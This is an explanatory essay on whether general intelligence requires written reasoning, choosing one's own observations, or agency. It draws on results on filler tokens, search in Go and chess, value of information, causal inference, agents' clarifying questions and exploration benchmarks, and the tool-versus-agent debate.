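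Meaningless tokens can help because they go through all the layers too, which gives the network more positions to work in parallel. In $38 \times 47 + 62 \times 29$, for example, one position holding only a filler number can work on the first product while another works on the second, and a later layer can combine the results. The filler has to come after the question because each position can draw only on text to its left. Repeating the problem has the further advantage that the first words of the second copy can draw on the whole of the first.

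Filler tokens don't add layers, however. They are the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so unlike the tokens in a chain of thought, they don't pass results on to later forward passes. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that all the extra computation therefore happens inside one forward pass over a longer text.

The benefit is modest and uneven. Greenblatt estimates that repeating the problem lengthens a capable model's horizon by a factor of about 1.3, and older models such as GPT-4 show no measurable gain. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 47% to 59% but cut Gemini 3 Pro's from 53% to 32%. Repeating the problem instead raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy to 68%. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found similarly mixed effects in the open model Qwen3-235B. On four-digit multiplication, using Fibonacci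 numbers as filler raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while using the names of animals or colours cut it to almost zero. No type of filler matched a written chain of thought.

### Combining two facts

Researchers call it two-hop reasoning when a model finds one fact and uses it to look up another. An example is the question "Which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age when he died?" Euler died at 76, and element 76 is osmium. Many people and models can recall each fact separately. To answer without writing out its reasoning, a model must find Euler's age, keep it internally and use it to look up the element.

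Greenblatt found that repeating such questions up to 20 times helps some models, and a follow-up post in January 2026 reported that recent models can combine two and even three facts without writing anything. But the ability seems to need scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters (weights), trained on a trillion tokens, on what may be the simplest version of the task. The prompt gives three people's birth years and says which of them was born in the same year as each of three others. It then asks when one of those others was born. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

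*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied a possible reason in small models trained on artificial facts. In the hardest questions, the linking item (the 76 in the Euler example) had never appeared as a link in a two-hop question during training, although the models had learned both facts. A standard transformer and a looped one each answered almost none of these questions. Zhang and Chen then built three versions of the looped transformer that convert the linking item into the form of an input token before the second loop. Two of them answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers, but their accuracy rose and then declined when they were trained to predict every token, as language models are.

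This suggests that extra depth alone may not be enough, because the second lookup needs the first result in a form it can use. A chain of thought provides that automatically, since once "76" is in the text, finding osmium takes only one lookup.

### A model built to decide in one pass

Some developers now sell single-step models. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, takes a description of a situation, a question and a list of options. It returns a probability for each option in about 0.2 seconds, using one forward pass. It is designed to make quick decisions inside an agent's loop while a language model does the writing.

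Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, tested Jev on 738 decision questions from existing benchmarks. An open language model, Qwen3.8-27B, could answer 646 of them in one pass and needed written reasoning for the other 92. Jev got 97.5% of the first group right, but only 74% of the second. Its accuracy fell from 99% on questions that took Qwen fewer than 250 tokens of reasoning to 50% on those that took more than 4,000. Qwen stayed above 94% throughout when it could reason, partly because the researchers had removed questions that it usually got wrong even with reasoning.

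Nearly nine in ten of these questions needed no written steps, which supports the idea that one pass is enough for many practical decisions. But the proportion depends on the choice of benchmarks, and it might be quite different for finding faults in a factory.

A second experiment used logs in which people join and leave projects. Jev always correctly identified what happened to someone on a given day, even in a log of 20,000 tokens. But after 16 changes, it correctly identified which projects the person belonged to only 53–80% of the time, depending on the log's length. The last entry about each project settles whether the person still belongs to it, and a network can check all the projects in parallel, so the limits on sequential computation cannot explain these errors. Jev's score rose to 100% when the researchers deleted everyone else's entries, which shows that similar records about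 other people had been interfering. A model can therefore fail in one pass well before it reaches any proven theoretical limit.

### What search adds in Go and chess

Board games allow a more direct comparison. The same neural network can pick a move in one forward pass, or it can guide a search through possible continuations, and matches then show how much the search was worth. Playing strength is usually given in Elo points. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent can expect a share of the points equal to

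$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

which is about 76% for a gap of 200 and 91% for 400.

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the full program an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The network alone, playing the most probable move from a single pass, reached 3,055. Taken literally, the Elo formula gives the network one win in about 200,000 games against the full program, though no match could check this. The network was still rated nearly as high as AlphaGo Fan, which used search to beat the European champion in 2015 and had a rating of 3,144.

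The gap is smaller in chess. The table's chess ratings come from a tournament in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). Both chess programs searched 400 simulated continuations per move. The Go and chess ratings are on different scales, so only the gaps within each row are meaningful.

| Program | Network alone, one pass | With search |
|---|---|---|
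| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 |

Even Leela's gap of 566 points means that the searching version should take about 96% of the points against its own network.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a transformer that plays chess without search. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which they call grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. The lower figure is probably the better guide to its strength. They suggest the ratings differ because people tend to resign lost positions where programs play on, and because programs take more advantage of its occasional tactical mistakes.

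"Without search" also needs qualifying. The network scores one legal move at a time, so choosing a move takes some 20 to 30 passes. It also needed help with two problems that come from having no memory of the game and have little to do with judging a position. First, its input is only the current position, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The researchers added a rule to check for this. Second, when it was winning easily, several moves would get the top score, and without a record of its previous moves it could switch between winning plans and sometimes fail to win. In those positions, the researchers let Stockfish, a chess engine that does search, choose among the network's best moves.

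Later networks do better with a single pass. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) reports a rating of 2,374 for a network that chooses its move in one pass, compared with 2,299 for the earlier transformer, and the network uses less than 2% as much computation per move. The same network reaches 2,466 when it scores every legal move.

Some of these networks' mistakes come from how far ahead they need to see. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, gave the one-pass Chessformer positions with a forced checkmate. It solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer mates also give it more chances to make a mistake, because every move has to be right. Dividing each score by the one before roughly removes this effect, assuming that a mate in five becomes a typical mate in four after the first move. The first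 move itself still gets harder to find, with the chance of finding it falling from about 99% for mates in two to 94%, 83% and 75% for mates in three, four and five. Even so, finding the first move of a mate in five 75% of the time is a lot for a single pass.

### Compressing search into a fast response

AlphaGo Zero's training shows where this ability comes from. For a position $s$, the network returns move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win. During training games, the program did not simply play the network's favourite move. It ran a search of 1,600 simulations, each of which followed promising moves to a new position and had the network evaluate it. The more often the search tried a move, the higher that move's probability in a new distribution $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which usually favoured much stronger moves than $\mathbf{p}$ did. Training then adjusted the weights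 $\theta$ to reduce

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the actual result of the game. The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the result, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search. The last keeps the weights small.

The network thus learns to predict in one pass what a search with about 1,600 passes would recommend. The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better targets for the next round of training. The final version trained on 29 million games produced this way.

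The chess networks acquired their skill in a similar way. Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on 15.3 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela's network learns to match how often a search visited each move. The networks can't just look up stored answers, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before. They have learned to approximate the results of search in general, but search produced the training signal in every case.

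Miłosz and colleagues tested whether Chessformer could improve without search by having it play against itself and rewarding it for the results. The best version gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network got wrong, the right move was its second choice, and the extra training mostly corrected such near misses. It recovered no solution to which the original network had given less than about a 5% probability. The experiment lasted only about 2,000 training steps and started from a network that had already learned from search, so it doesn't show that longer training would fail. It does suggest that search was finding moves the network would hardly ever have tried on its own.

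Developers can compress written reasoning in a similar way, by training a language model to give directly the answers that it, or another model, reached through a chain of thought. *Ceiling of a Task* notes that the resulting model still has the limits of any model that answers in one pass. The compression also doesn't seem to happen without such training. Yang and colleagues trained an open imitation of Jev from two starting points, a plain language model and a version that had learned to reason in writing. On real decision questions, the 4-billion-parameter versions scored 87.2% and 87.4%, and the 9-billion-parameter versions both scored 90.1%. Having learned to reason in writing apparently helped only when the model could write. In Go and chess, by contrast, developers trained the model's one-pass answer to match the result of the search.

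A fast response can therefore contain the results of a lot of earlier slow work, and a system that receives enough of them may rarely need to search on familiar problems. For an unfamiliar problem, somebody or something has to do the slow work first. AlphaGo Zero could do its own because it had the rules of Go, which determine exactly what position follows any move, so it could try out millions of continuations in simulation. The technician at the bottling plant has no such rules for a machine with an unknown fault, and may have to loosen a belt to find out what happens.

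## Why would an intelligent system need to choose its own observations?

The technician loosens the belt to learn something they could not work out from the fault report. In the earlier example, a failed capacitor is 60% likely and a worn bearing 40%. A model that reads the report gets the same text whichever part has failed, so its chance of giving any particular reply is the same in both cases. However long it reasons, it can name the right fault at most 60% of the time. Written steps and extra layers help a model that needs more computation, but they can't supply the missing information, which requires a new observation.

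A model doesn't have to choose its own observations if someone else takes every possible reading and puts them all in the prompt. Whether this is practical depends on how much time and money the readings take, and on whether the result of one affects which to take next.

### Ten questions or 1,023

A row of 1,024 cells contains 0s followed by 1s. The first 1 is equally likely to be in any cell, so there may be no 0s. Each question reveals one cell, and the aim is to find the first 1.

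If each question can depend on the last answer, ten questions are enough. The first is about cell 512. If that cell holds a 1, the first 1 is in cells 1 to 512; otherwise, it is in cells 513 to 1,024. Each answer halves the number of possibilities, so ten answers narrow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possibilities to one.

Someone who has to fix all the questions in advance needs 1,023 of them. A row whose first 1 is in cell 300 differs from a row whose first 1 is in cell 301 only in cell 300, so a list that leaves out that cell can't distinguish them. The same is true of every other cell except the last, which always contains a 1. Ten questions fixed in advance have only eleven possible sets of answers, so the best guess afterwards is right 11 times in 1,024, or about 1% of the time.

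Even a little feedback greatly reduces the number of questions needed. With two rounds, 62 are enough. Checking 31 evenly spaced cells narrows the search to a block of 32, and checking 31 more finds the first 1 within that block.

However, the advantage depends on which questions we can ask. If we could ask any yes-or-no question about the position, ten questions fixed in advance would be enough, because we could number the cells from 0 to 1,023 and ask for each binary digit of the cell's number. Adaptive choice also doesn't help when the unknown facts are independent. To learn the settings of ten unrelated switches, we have to look at all ten, and the order doesn't matter.

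A single-step model can also get around the problem by writing out the halving procedure in one answer and leaving a person or a short program to carry it out. Each question still depends on the earlier answers, but the model doesn't have to run again. This works because every answer is a 0 or a 1 and the same rule covers both. A plan written in advance may have no branch for an observation that nobody expected, such as a noise a technician hears after loosening a belt.

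### What a fact is worth

Observations cost time and money, so a sensible system makes only those that are worth it. The value of information is the amount by which an observation improves the expected result of the best decision:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

Here $a$ is the action, $o$ is what the observation reveals, and $U$ is the payoff. The system chooses its action after seeing $o$ in the first term and without seeing it in the second.

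Suppose that replacing the wrong part wastes £1,000. With a 60% chance of a failed capacitor and a 40% chance of a worn bearing, the technician's best choice is to replace the capacitor, at an expected waste of £400. The reading from the earlier example occurs with 90% of worn bearings and 20% of failed capacitors. If the technician checks for it, then replaces the bearing when it occurs and the capacitor when it doesn't, the choice is wrong in 12% of cases because a failed capacitor produced the reading, and in another 4% because a worn bearing did not. The expected waste falls to £160, so the technician should check for the reading if doing so costs less than the £240 it saves.

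The same reading would be worth nothing if the capacitor had been 95% likely from the start, because even a result that favored a worn bearing would raise the chance of one only to 19%, and the technician would still replace the capacitor. The value of an observation also changes as results come in. For example, a second thermometer is worth much less once someone has read the first.

A model that answers at once loses nothing when its input already includes every fact that could change the decision. Most benchmark questions meet this condition because their designers made sure the prompt determines the answer. A high score on them therefore doesn't measure how well a model notices missing information.

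### Seeing and doing

Some facts stay hidden however many observations a system collects, if it only watches. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an example with two variables: whether patients take a treatment and whether they recover. Half of the patients take it, and half of each group recover. The obvious explanation is that the treatment does nothing. But a population with four equally common kinds of patient would produce exactly the same records:

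| Takes the treatment | Recovers | Would recover if treated | Would recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In this population the treatment works, but the only patients who would benefit never take it. If everyone took it, three quarters would recover instead of half. An observer couldn't tell from the records of a billion patients whether the treatment works, but a trial that assigned it by coin toss to a few hundred patients could show that it does.

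Observation can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In another of their examples, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody were. The records are misleading because doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this example only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure.

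The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three layers: seeing (what goes with what), doing (what would happen if we acted) and imagining (what would have happened if we had acted differently). Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem establishes that facts at one layer almost never determine the facts at the layers above. "Almost never" means that a causal system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between seeing and doing, there are no exceptions. Neither more computation nor more data of the same kind can change this.

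Observations can leave out a lot of knowledge about the effects of interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a description of constant length is enough to answer every question about observations, but the description needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the system's size.

The theorem concerns what we can infer from data alone. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against treating it as a general impossibility result, and much of their paper explains how to infer effects from observations when we already know part of the causal structure. For example, if we know that nothing influences both who takes a treatment and who recovers, the difference in recovery rates between treated and untreated people is the treatment's effect. The theorem also doesn't specify who must run an experiment, so a system that has never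 acted can use the results of someone else's.

### Learning from other people's experiments

A language model's training text describes many experiments, from clinical trials to programmers' attempts to track down a bug. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. They ask whether a system could also learn from such records how to run its own experiments.

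In the simplest test, five variables influenced each other in a pattern that changed every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the others. It then received a goal, such as making variable E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. A neural network learned only by imitating recordings of the expert. In those recordings, variable D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran its own experiments, discovered the link and got nearly the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much more closely than did those of simple rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had given the highest value.

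A harder version had ten variables, and a cue marked five of them as relevant. The network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations absent from the recordings.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The task was a game in which one feature of the objects (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward, and the player could change objects to find out which. Given four worked examples in the prompt, Chinchilla could find the right feature even when that feature had never been the answer in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

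So a system can learn how to experiment without acting during training, as long as its data include experiments. After training, the networks still had to intervene, and a follow-up test confirmed that watching the new system was not enough. Similarly, a model trained on a thousand repair records may learn to suggest loosening the belt, but those records don't show whether the belt on a particular machine is slipping.

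The simplest test also required less choice than it might seem, because the expert tried every variable regardless of earlier results. A fixed list of experiments would have worked just as well, and someone else could have run them and sent the model the results. That is feasible with five variables, but with thousands of possible causes it has the same difficulty as the 1,023 questions.

Lampinen and colleagues used small systems with few possible experiments, and they don't suggest that passive training is as good as active training. Choosing the training data can greatly reduce how much is needed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) compared ways of adapting a language model to people's preferences. An algorithm that chose which comparisons to collect by how informative they were likely to be needed less than a tenth as many as training on a fixed set. The paper extrapolates to a thousandfold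 reduction at a million comparisons.

### Do language models ask for missing facts?

For a system that talks to people, the easiest experiment is often to ask a question. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models problems that each lacked exactly one fact and had them pick, from a list, the question that would supply it. The logic problems give rules about a person's traits, such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, then she is stubborn." The model has to find which unknown trait would settle whether Alice has another trait, such as being pleasant.

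OpenAI's o1-preview chose a correct question to ask for 91% of incomplete school math word problems, but for only 50% of logic problems and 42% of block-stacking planning problems. Difficulty solving the complete problems doesn't fully explain these scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve at least one completed version of every logic problem, yet it chose a correct question only 37% of the time.

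The prompt contained everything needed to work out what to ask, and a mechanical search ten steps deep found the answer for 99.8% of the logic problems. The models' errors were therefore computational, even though the task was about missing information. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

Choosing from a list is also easier than realising mid-task that there is something to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each on workplace tasks with missing details, and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude's 50%, so they might already have built on a wrong guess.

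Much newer models don't reliably ask either. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, and 53% concerned something the user had already stated. Even when agents asked about an omitted requirement in an information task, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% when they received the original request. This may be partly because the simulated users limited what agents could learn by asking.

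*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with a meaningless placeholder and let models either act or ask. In some replies, the models acknowledged that the task was missing but acted anyway.

Asking for information would often help an agent succeed. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that if agents received the information they request, their success rate on tasks with unclear goals would rise by about 15 percentage points, though they would still break nearly as many constraints.

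Training can change this behaviour. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent according to how much a clarification was worth. The agent then asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions, and it correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including those with complete instructions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask a simulated user relevant, answerable questions before starting a programming task. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Extra questions took the user's time and also cluttered the prompt with irrelevant answers, which a language model, unlike an ideal decision-maker, may fail to ignore. These results suggest that the reluctance to ask is mostly a habit from training, and that a model with fixed weights can have a better habit.

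### Do they explore well?

Exploring is harder than asking because an action that provides information may give a poor result. The standard test is the multi-armed bandit, a row of buttons with different average rewards that the player has to discover by pressing them. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 50 presses each, keeping all earlier presses and rewards in the prompt. With ten buttons, the 27-billion-parameter model tried an average of only 6.5 even when it reasoned in writing, and it rarely tried a new one after the tenth press. Without written reasoning, it tried about a quarter of them.

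The model could calculate which button to press under a better method, but it usually pressed a different one. The researchers told it to score each button by adding the average reward so far to a bonus for buttons it had rarely pressed, then press the button with the highest score. Its calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. When the researchers had it start by trying every button once, it performed nearly as well as the standard algorithm. So it could use the information well enough but didn't collect it, and a one-line rule in the harness would have made up for that.

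Gemma 2 is small and old, but *Failing to Explore* (2026) found the same tendency in GPT-5 models. They settled too early on mediocre solutions, gained little from extra attempts and did worse than simple exploration algorithms. Results consistently improved when the harness divided the attempts among independent runs or periodically summarised the history.

Models may settle early partly because of prior knowledge. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave the actions labels that hinted at their rewards. Models then explored less, which improved their results when the hints were right and made them much worse when the hints were wrong. Similarly, having read thousands of repair records helps a model with an ordinary fault but can mislead it when a fault only looks ordinary.

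In *ExplorationBench*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately made prior knowledge misleading. Their AlienCode is a small programming language whose manual is wrong. For example, an undocumented rule alters every number, so a command to print 100 prints 127. Ten frontier systems could run up to 48 test programs over four rounds, and then had to solve 70 new problems without running anything. Their weights stayed fixed, and everything they learned had to fit in one context window.

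Before exploring, no system solved more than 16% of the problems. When the systems had the same number of extra turns to think as they would have had to explore, but saw no results from the language, they solved between 0.5% and 11%. With exploration, Claude Opus 5 reached 89% and GPT-5.6 Sol 88% in their best runs. This comparison cleanly separates the effect of more thinking from the effect of new information.

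The researchers also varied who chose the tests:

| Source of the test programs in AlienCode | Median score of the ten systems |
|---|---|
| The system itself, best of three runs | 67.4% |
| The same programs from that best run, replayed | 41.2% |
| A fixed random list | 5.7% |

The bottom two rows show how much the choice of tests matters, although an expert's fixed list might do much better than a random one. The gap between the top two is harder to interpret. The system sees identical evidence in both, so an ideal reasoner would score the same. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues conclude that systems learn more when they design the experiments themselves. But the top row uses each system's best run out of three, while the replay is a single run, and luck affects the scores a lot. If we average each system's three runs instead, the median is 43%, close to the replay's score. This comparison is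 also biased, since the weaker runs may have used worse tests.

In a second world, AlienLogic, which changes the rules of formal proof, systems did as well with replayed tests as with tests they chose themselves. They scored a median of 22 points higher with replayed tests than with the fixed list. They did better still when given the correct rules, scoring 96–100% compared with 60–81% in their best explorations. But in AlienCode, seven of the ten systems did better in their best exploration than when they received all the rules at the start, perhaps because running programs gave them practice.

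Exploration was also unreliable. Kimi K3 finished one AlienCode run at 79% and another at 6% with the same budget. Both worlds are much easier to experiment in than a factory, because the same test always gives the same result and a bad test does no damage.

### Does the system need a body?

Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that intelligence requires interaction, but that the interaction doesn't have to be physical. They call symbols grounded when the symbols get their meaning from consistent connections to something outside themselves. They define intelligence as having motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causality and the ability to learn from experience. In their view, language models have shown that prediction doesn't require grounding. They argue that the other three do require it, and that understanding causality also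 requires a loop in which the system acts and sees what changes. They think a digital environment with consistent rules can provide both the grounding and the loop. Their example is a language model that earns money online by selling code, keeps notes in files and asks a person to complete checks meant to block bots.

Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, takes the opposite view, that truly capable agents have to be embedded in physical reality, "not in a computer sandbox". Csaky reasons that limits on sensing, movement and energy shape what an agent is curious about and what it learns, but presents this as a research programme and has not yet tested it.

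Ma and Narayanan's conclusion depends heavily on their definition, which from the start excludes any system that never learns from experience. They concede that physical intuition may need a body, and they expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied form because good simulated worlds are hard to build. Still, the AlienCode results support their main point, since the systems learned the rules of an unfamiliar world that exists only as software. At the bottling plant, a model could read the temperature over a network and ask the technician to loosen the belt, so it would need hands only if nobody was there to help.

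## Must a generally intelligent system be an agent?

A model that outputs a request for a technician to loosen a belt is only giving advice. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such a system a tool and contrasted it with an agent, which carries out its own choices. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, the term "tool AI" comes from his critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned about dangerous AI.

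Karnofsky's example of a tool, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the driver can change the settings or ignore the route. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes the general definition. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. A tool then presents the result and some alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought most software could run either way, and that a generally intelligent system would be far safer as a tool.

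This definition concerns who carries out the action. It takes the data as given, so it doesn't cover who chooses what to observe. A model that can read any sensor at the bottling plant but can't operate a switch is arguably still a tool, even though it decides which sensors to read.

People who say that general intelligence requires agency may mean that agency is part of the definition, that a system can't acquire intelligence without acting, or that it can't use its intelligence without acting. One of these claims can be true without the others. An engineer who now only advises by phone acquired her knowledge by acting, but other people carry out her advice. The chess transformer that learned from Stockfish's evaluations played no games in training, but it acts when it plays a match.

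### Is agency part of what intelligence means?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are already generally intelligent. They start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They look for three levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for UC San Diego. The lowest is adequate conversation, and in a Turing test reported in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The next is gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. In February, Chen and colleagues judged that models had reached the first two levels. Since then, AI systems have proved major mathematical results,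 so the highest level no longer looks remote, at least in mathematics.

Marcus objects in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks, which test specific abilities under controlled conditions, does not amount to general intelligence. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to benchmarks for agents.

In their comment, quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They accept that language models don't form independent goals or start anything unprompted, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

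An agent in Karnofsky's sense doesn't need this kind of autonomy, because it can pursue a goal that a user has set. Chen and colleagues could therefore be right about autonomy, and it would still be unclear whether a system has to act. The oracle comparison also leaves out how the oracle learned its answers. An oracle that can always name the fault in a bottling machine must somehow have found out the motor's temperature.

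When discussing hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things confidently, Chen and colleagues point out that people have false memories too and we still consider them intelligent. Whether a system needs lasting memory is a separate question. David Duffy, a commenter on the Daily Nous page, likens a model's failure to recall earlier conversations to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely impairs the formation of new memories. He doesn't think such a deficit rules out general intelligence. This seems right for knowledge and reasoning. But if the definition requires almost all human cognitive tasks, the deficit prevents quite a few of them, such as remembering on Thursday a repair made on Monday.

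Another commenter, Will Conner, finds it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. Conner thinks Chen and colleagues barely argue against this. They warn against confusing intelligence with autonomy just because humans have both, and add that autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Neither remark shows that general intelligence can exist without autonomy.

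The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting there, raises an older objection to judging intelligence by output. A big enough look-up table could contain a good reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table for conversations of 1,000 tokens would need about $10^{4{,}699}$ entries, but Maudlin's point doesn't depend on whether anyone could build it. A table that listed an action for every history would be an agent by Legg and Hutter's definition, possibly with a very high score, but Maudlin would presumably still call it unintelligent. The objection is to how the table produces its output, so someone who agrees with it could still think that a system that never acts is intelligent.

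Experiments can't determine how to define general intelligence. A definition that doesn't mention agency may still require it if the tasks a system must be able to do include ones that need agency. For example, many people do the cognitive task of planning a week of repairs and changing the plan when a part doesn't arrive.

### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern argues that agents will be better than tools at both acting and thinking. The argument about acting is mostly about speed. If a person approves every decision of a trading algorithm and accounts for half of the delay, no improvement to the algorithm can make the whole process more than twice as fast. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players use chess programs during the game, human players at first chose most of the moves, but from around 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as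 a misplaced click. Users also usually want the result more than the advice. Drivers, for example, care more about arriving than about getting directions.

This gives companies a good reason to build agents, but it doesn't show that agents are more intelligent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) criticises the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues its own goals. According to Gwern, Drexler expects specialised tools to win commercially despite the benefits of agency.

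Gwern's argument about thinking is that a system can reason and learn better if it makes choices at every stage:

| Stage | What the system can choose |
|---|---|
| Computing an answer | Which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to continue, when to consult a memory |
| Training | Which examples to learn from, how much to adjust the weights |
| Collecting data | Which new example to ask about |
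| Designing the network | How many layers to use, how to connect them |
| Acting in the world | Which experiment or move to try next |

In a simple classification problem, a learner that picks its own examples can reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$ with on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labelled examples, instead of $1/\varepsilon$. For one error in 1,000, that is roughly ten examples instead of 1,000, for the same reason that ten adaptive questions were enough to find the first 1 in a row of cells.

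Acting can also produce data that would otherwise be rare. A recording of a robot arm moving at random would probably contain no successful grips, because gripping takes a long series of precise movements. A system could not learn to grip from such a recording. An agent can try its best sequence of movements, see how far it gets, and improve the sequence. Similarly, the original AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself.

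But Gwern uses "action" very broadly. By his standard, a transformer takes many actions in a single forward pass, because attention selects what to focus on. A tool in Karnofsky's sense can make those selections and still leave the user to act on its output. The finished system also doesn't have to make the choices involved in its training and design. AlphaGo Zero's network needed 29 million games of self-play to train, but once trained it can judge a position in one pass. Gwern's examples are good evidence that someone or something has to explore before intelligence develops, but they don't show that the finished system has to keep exploring.

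### Are tools a special case of agents?

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can decide to do nothing except communicate, and it then behaves just like a tool. If $T$ is the set of possible tools, $A$ is the set of possible agents and $V$ measures performance, then

$$T \subseteq A \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi)$$

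The inequality is correct because the best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any subset. However, it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while developers can use only the systems their training finds. Gwern therefore adds two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where actions don't help, and where they do help, it needs a long enough future for the benefits to outweigh the losses from exploring.

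Either condition can fail. Suppose a tool always recommends the standard repair, while an agent can also try 20 adjustments to the machine at a cost of £100 each. One of them would save £50 on every later repair, but the agent doesn't know which. If it tries them all, it spends £2,000 and needs 40 repairs to break even. If the plant will scrap the machine after 30 repairs, the tool is the better choice. Real agents also waste their options. Those in *PersonaCUABench* asked users for information the users had already given them.

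The inequality also allows a tie, and Gwern acknowledges that a reader could accept the proof and still think tools and agents equally intelligent. They tie whenever the prompt already contains everything that matters. When actions help, the result depends on whether we compare the agent with a tool alone or with a tool and a person working together. A tool can't loosen a belt on its own, for example, but it can with a technician. Given plenty of time, the pair can carry out any plan within a person's physical abilities, so the agent's advantage is mainly that it is faster and cheaper. But some tasks, such as keeping a drone steady in the wind, leave no time for a person to act on the tool's output.

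The proof also does little to address Karnofsky's safety concern, because an agent that refrains from acting resembles a tool only until it chooses to act.

### Intelligence from prediction

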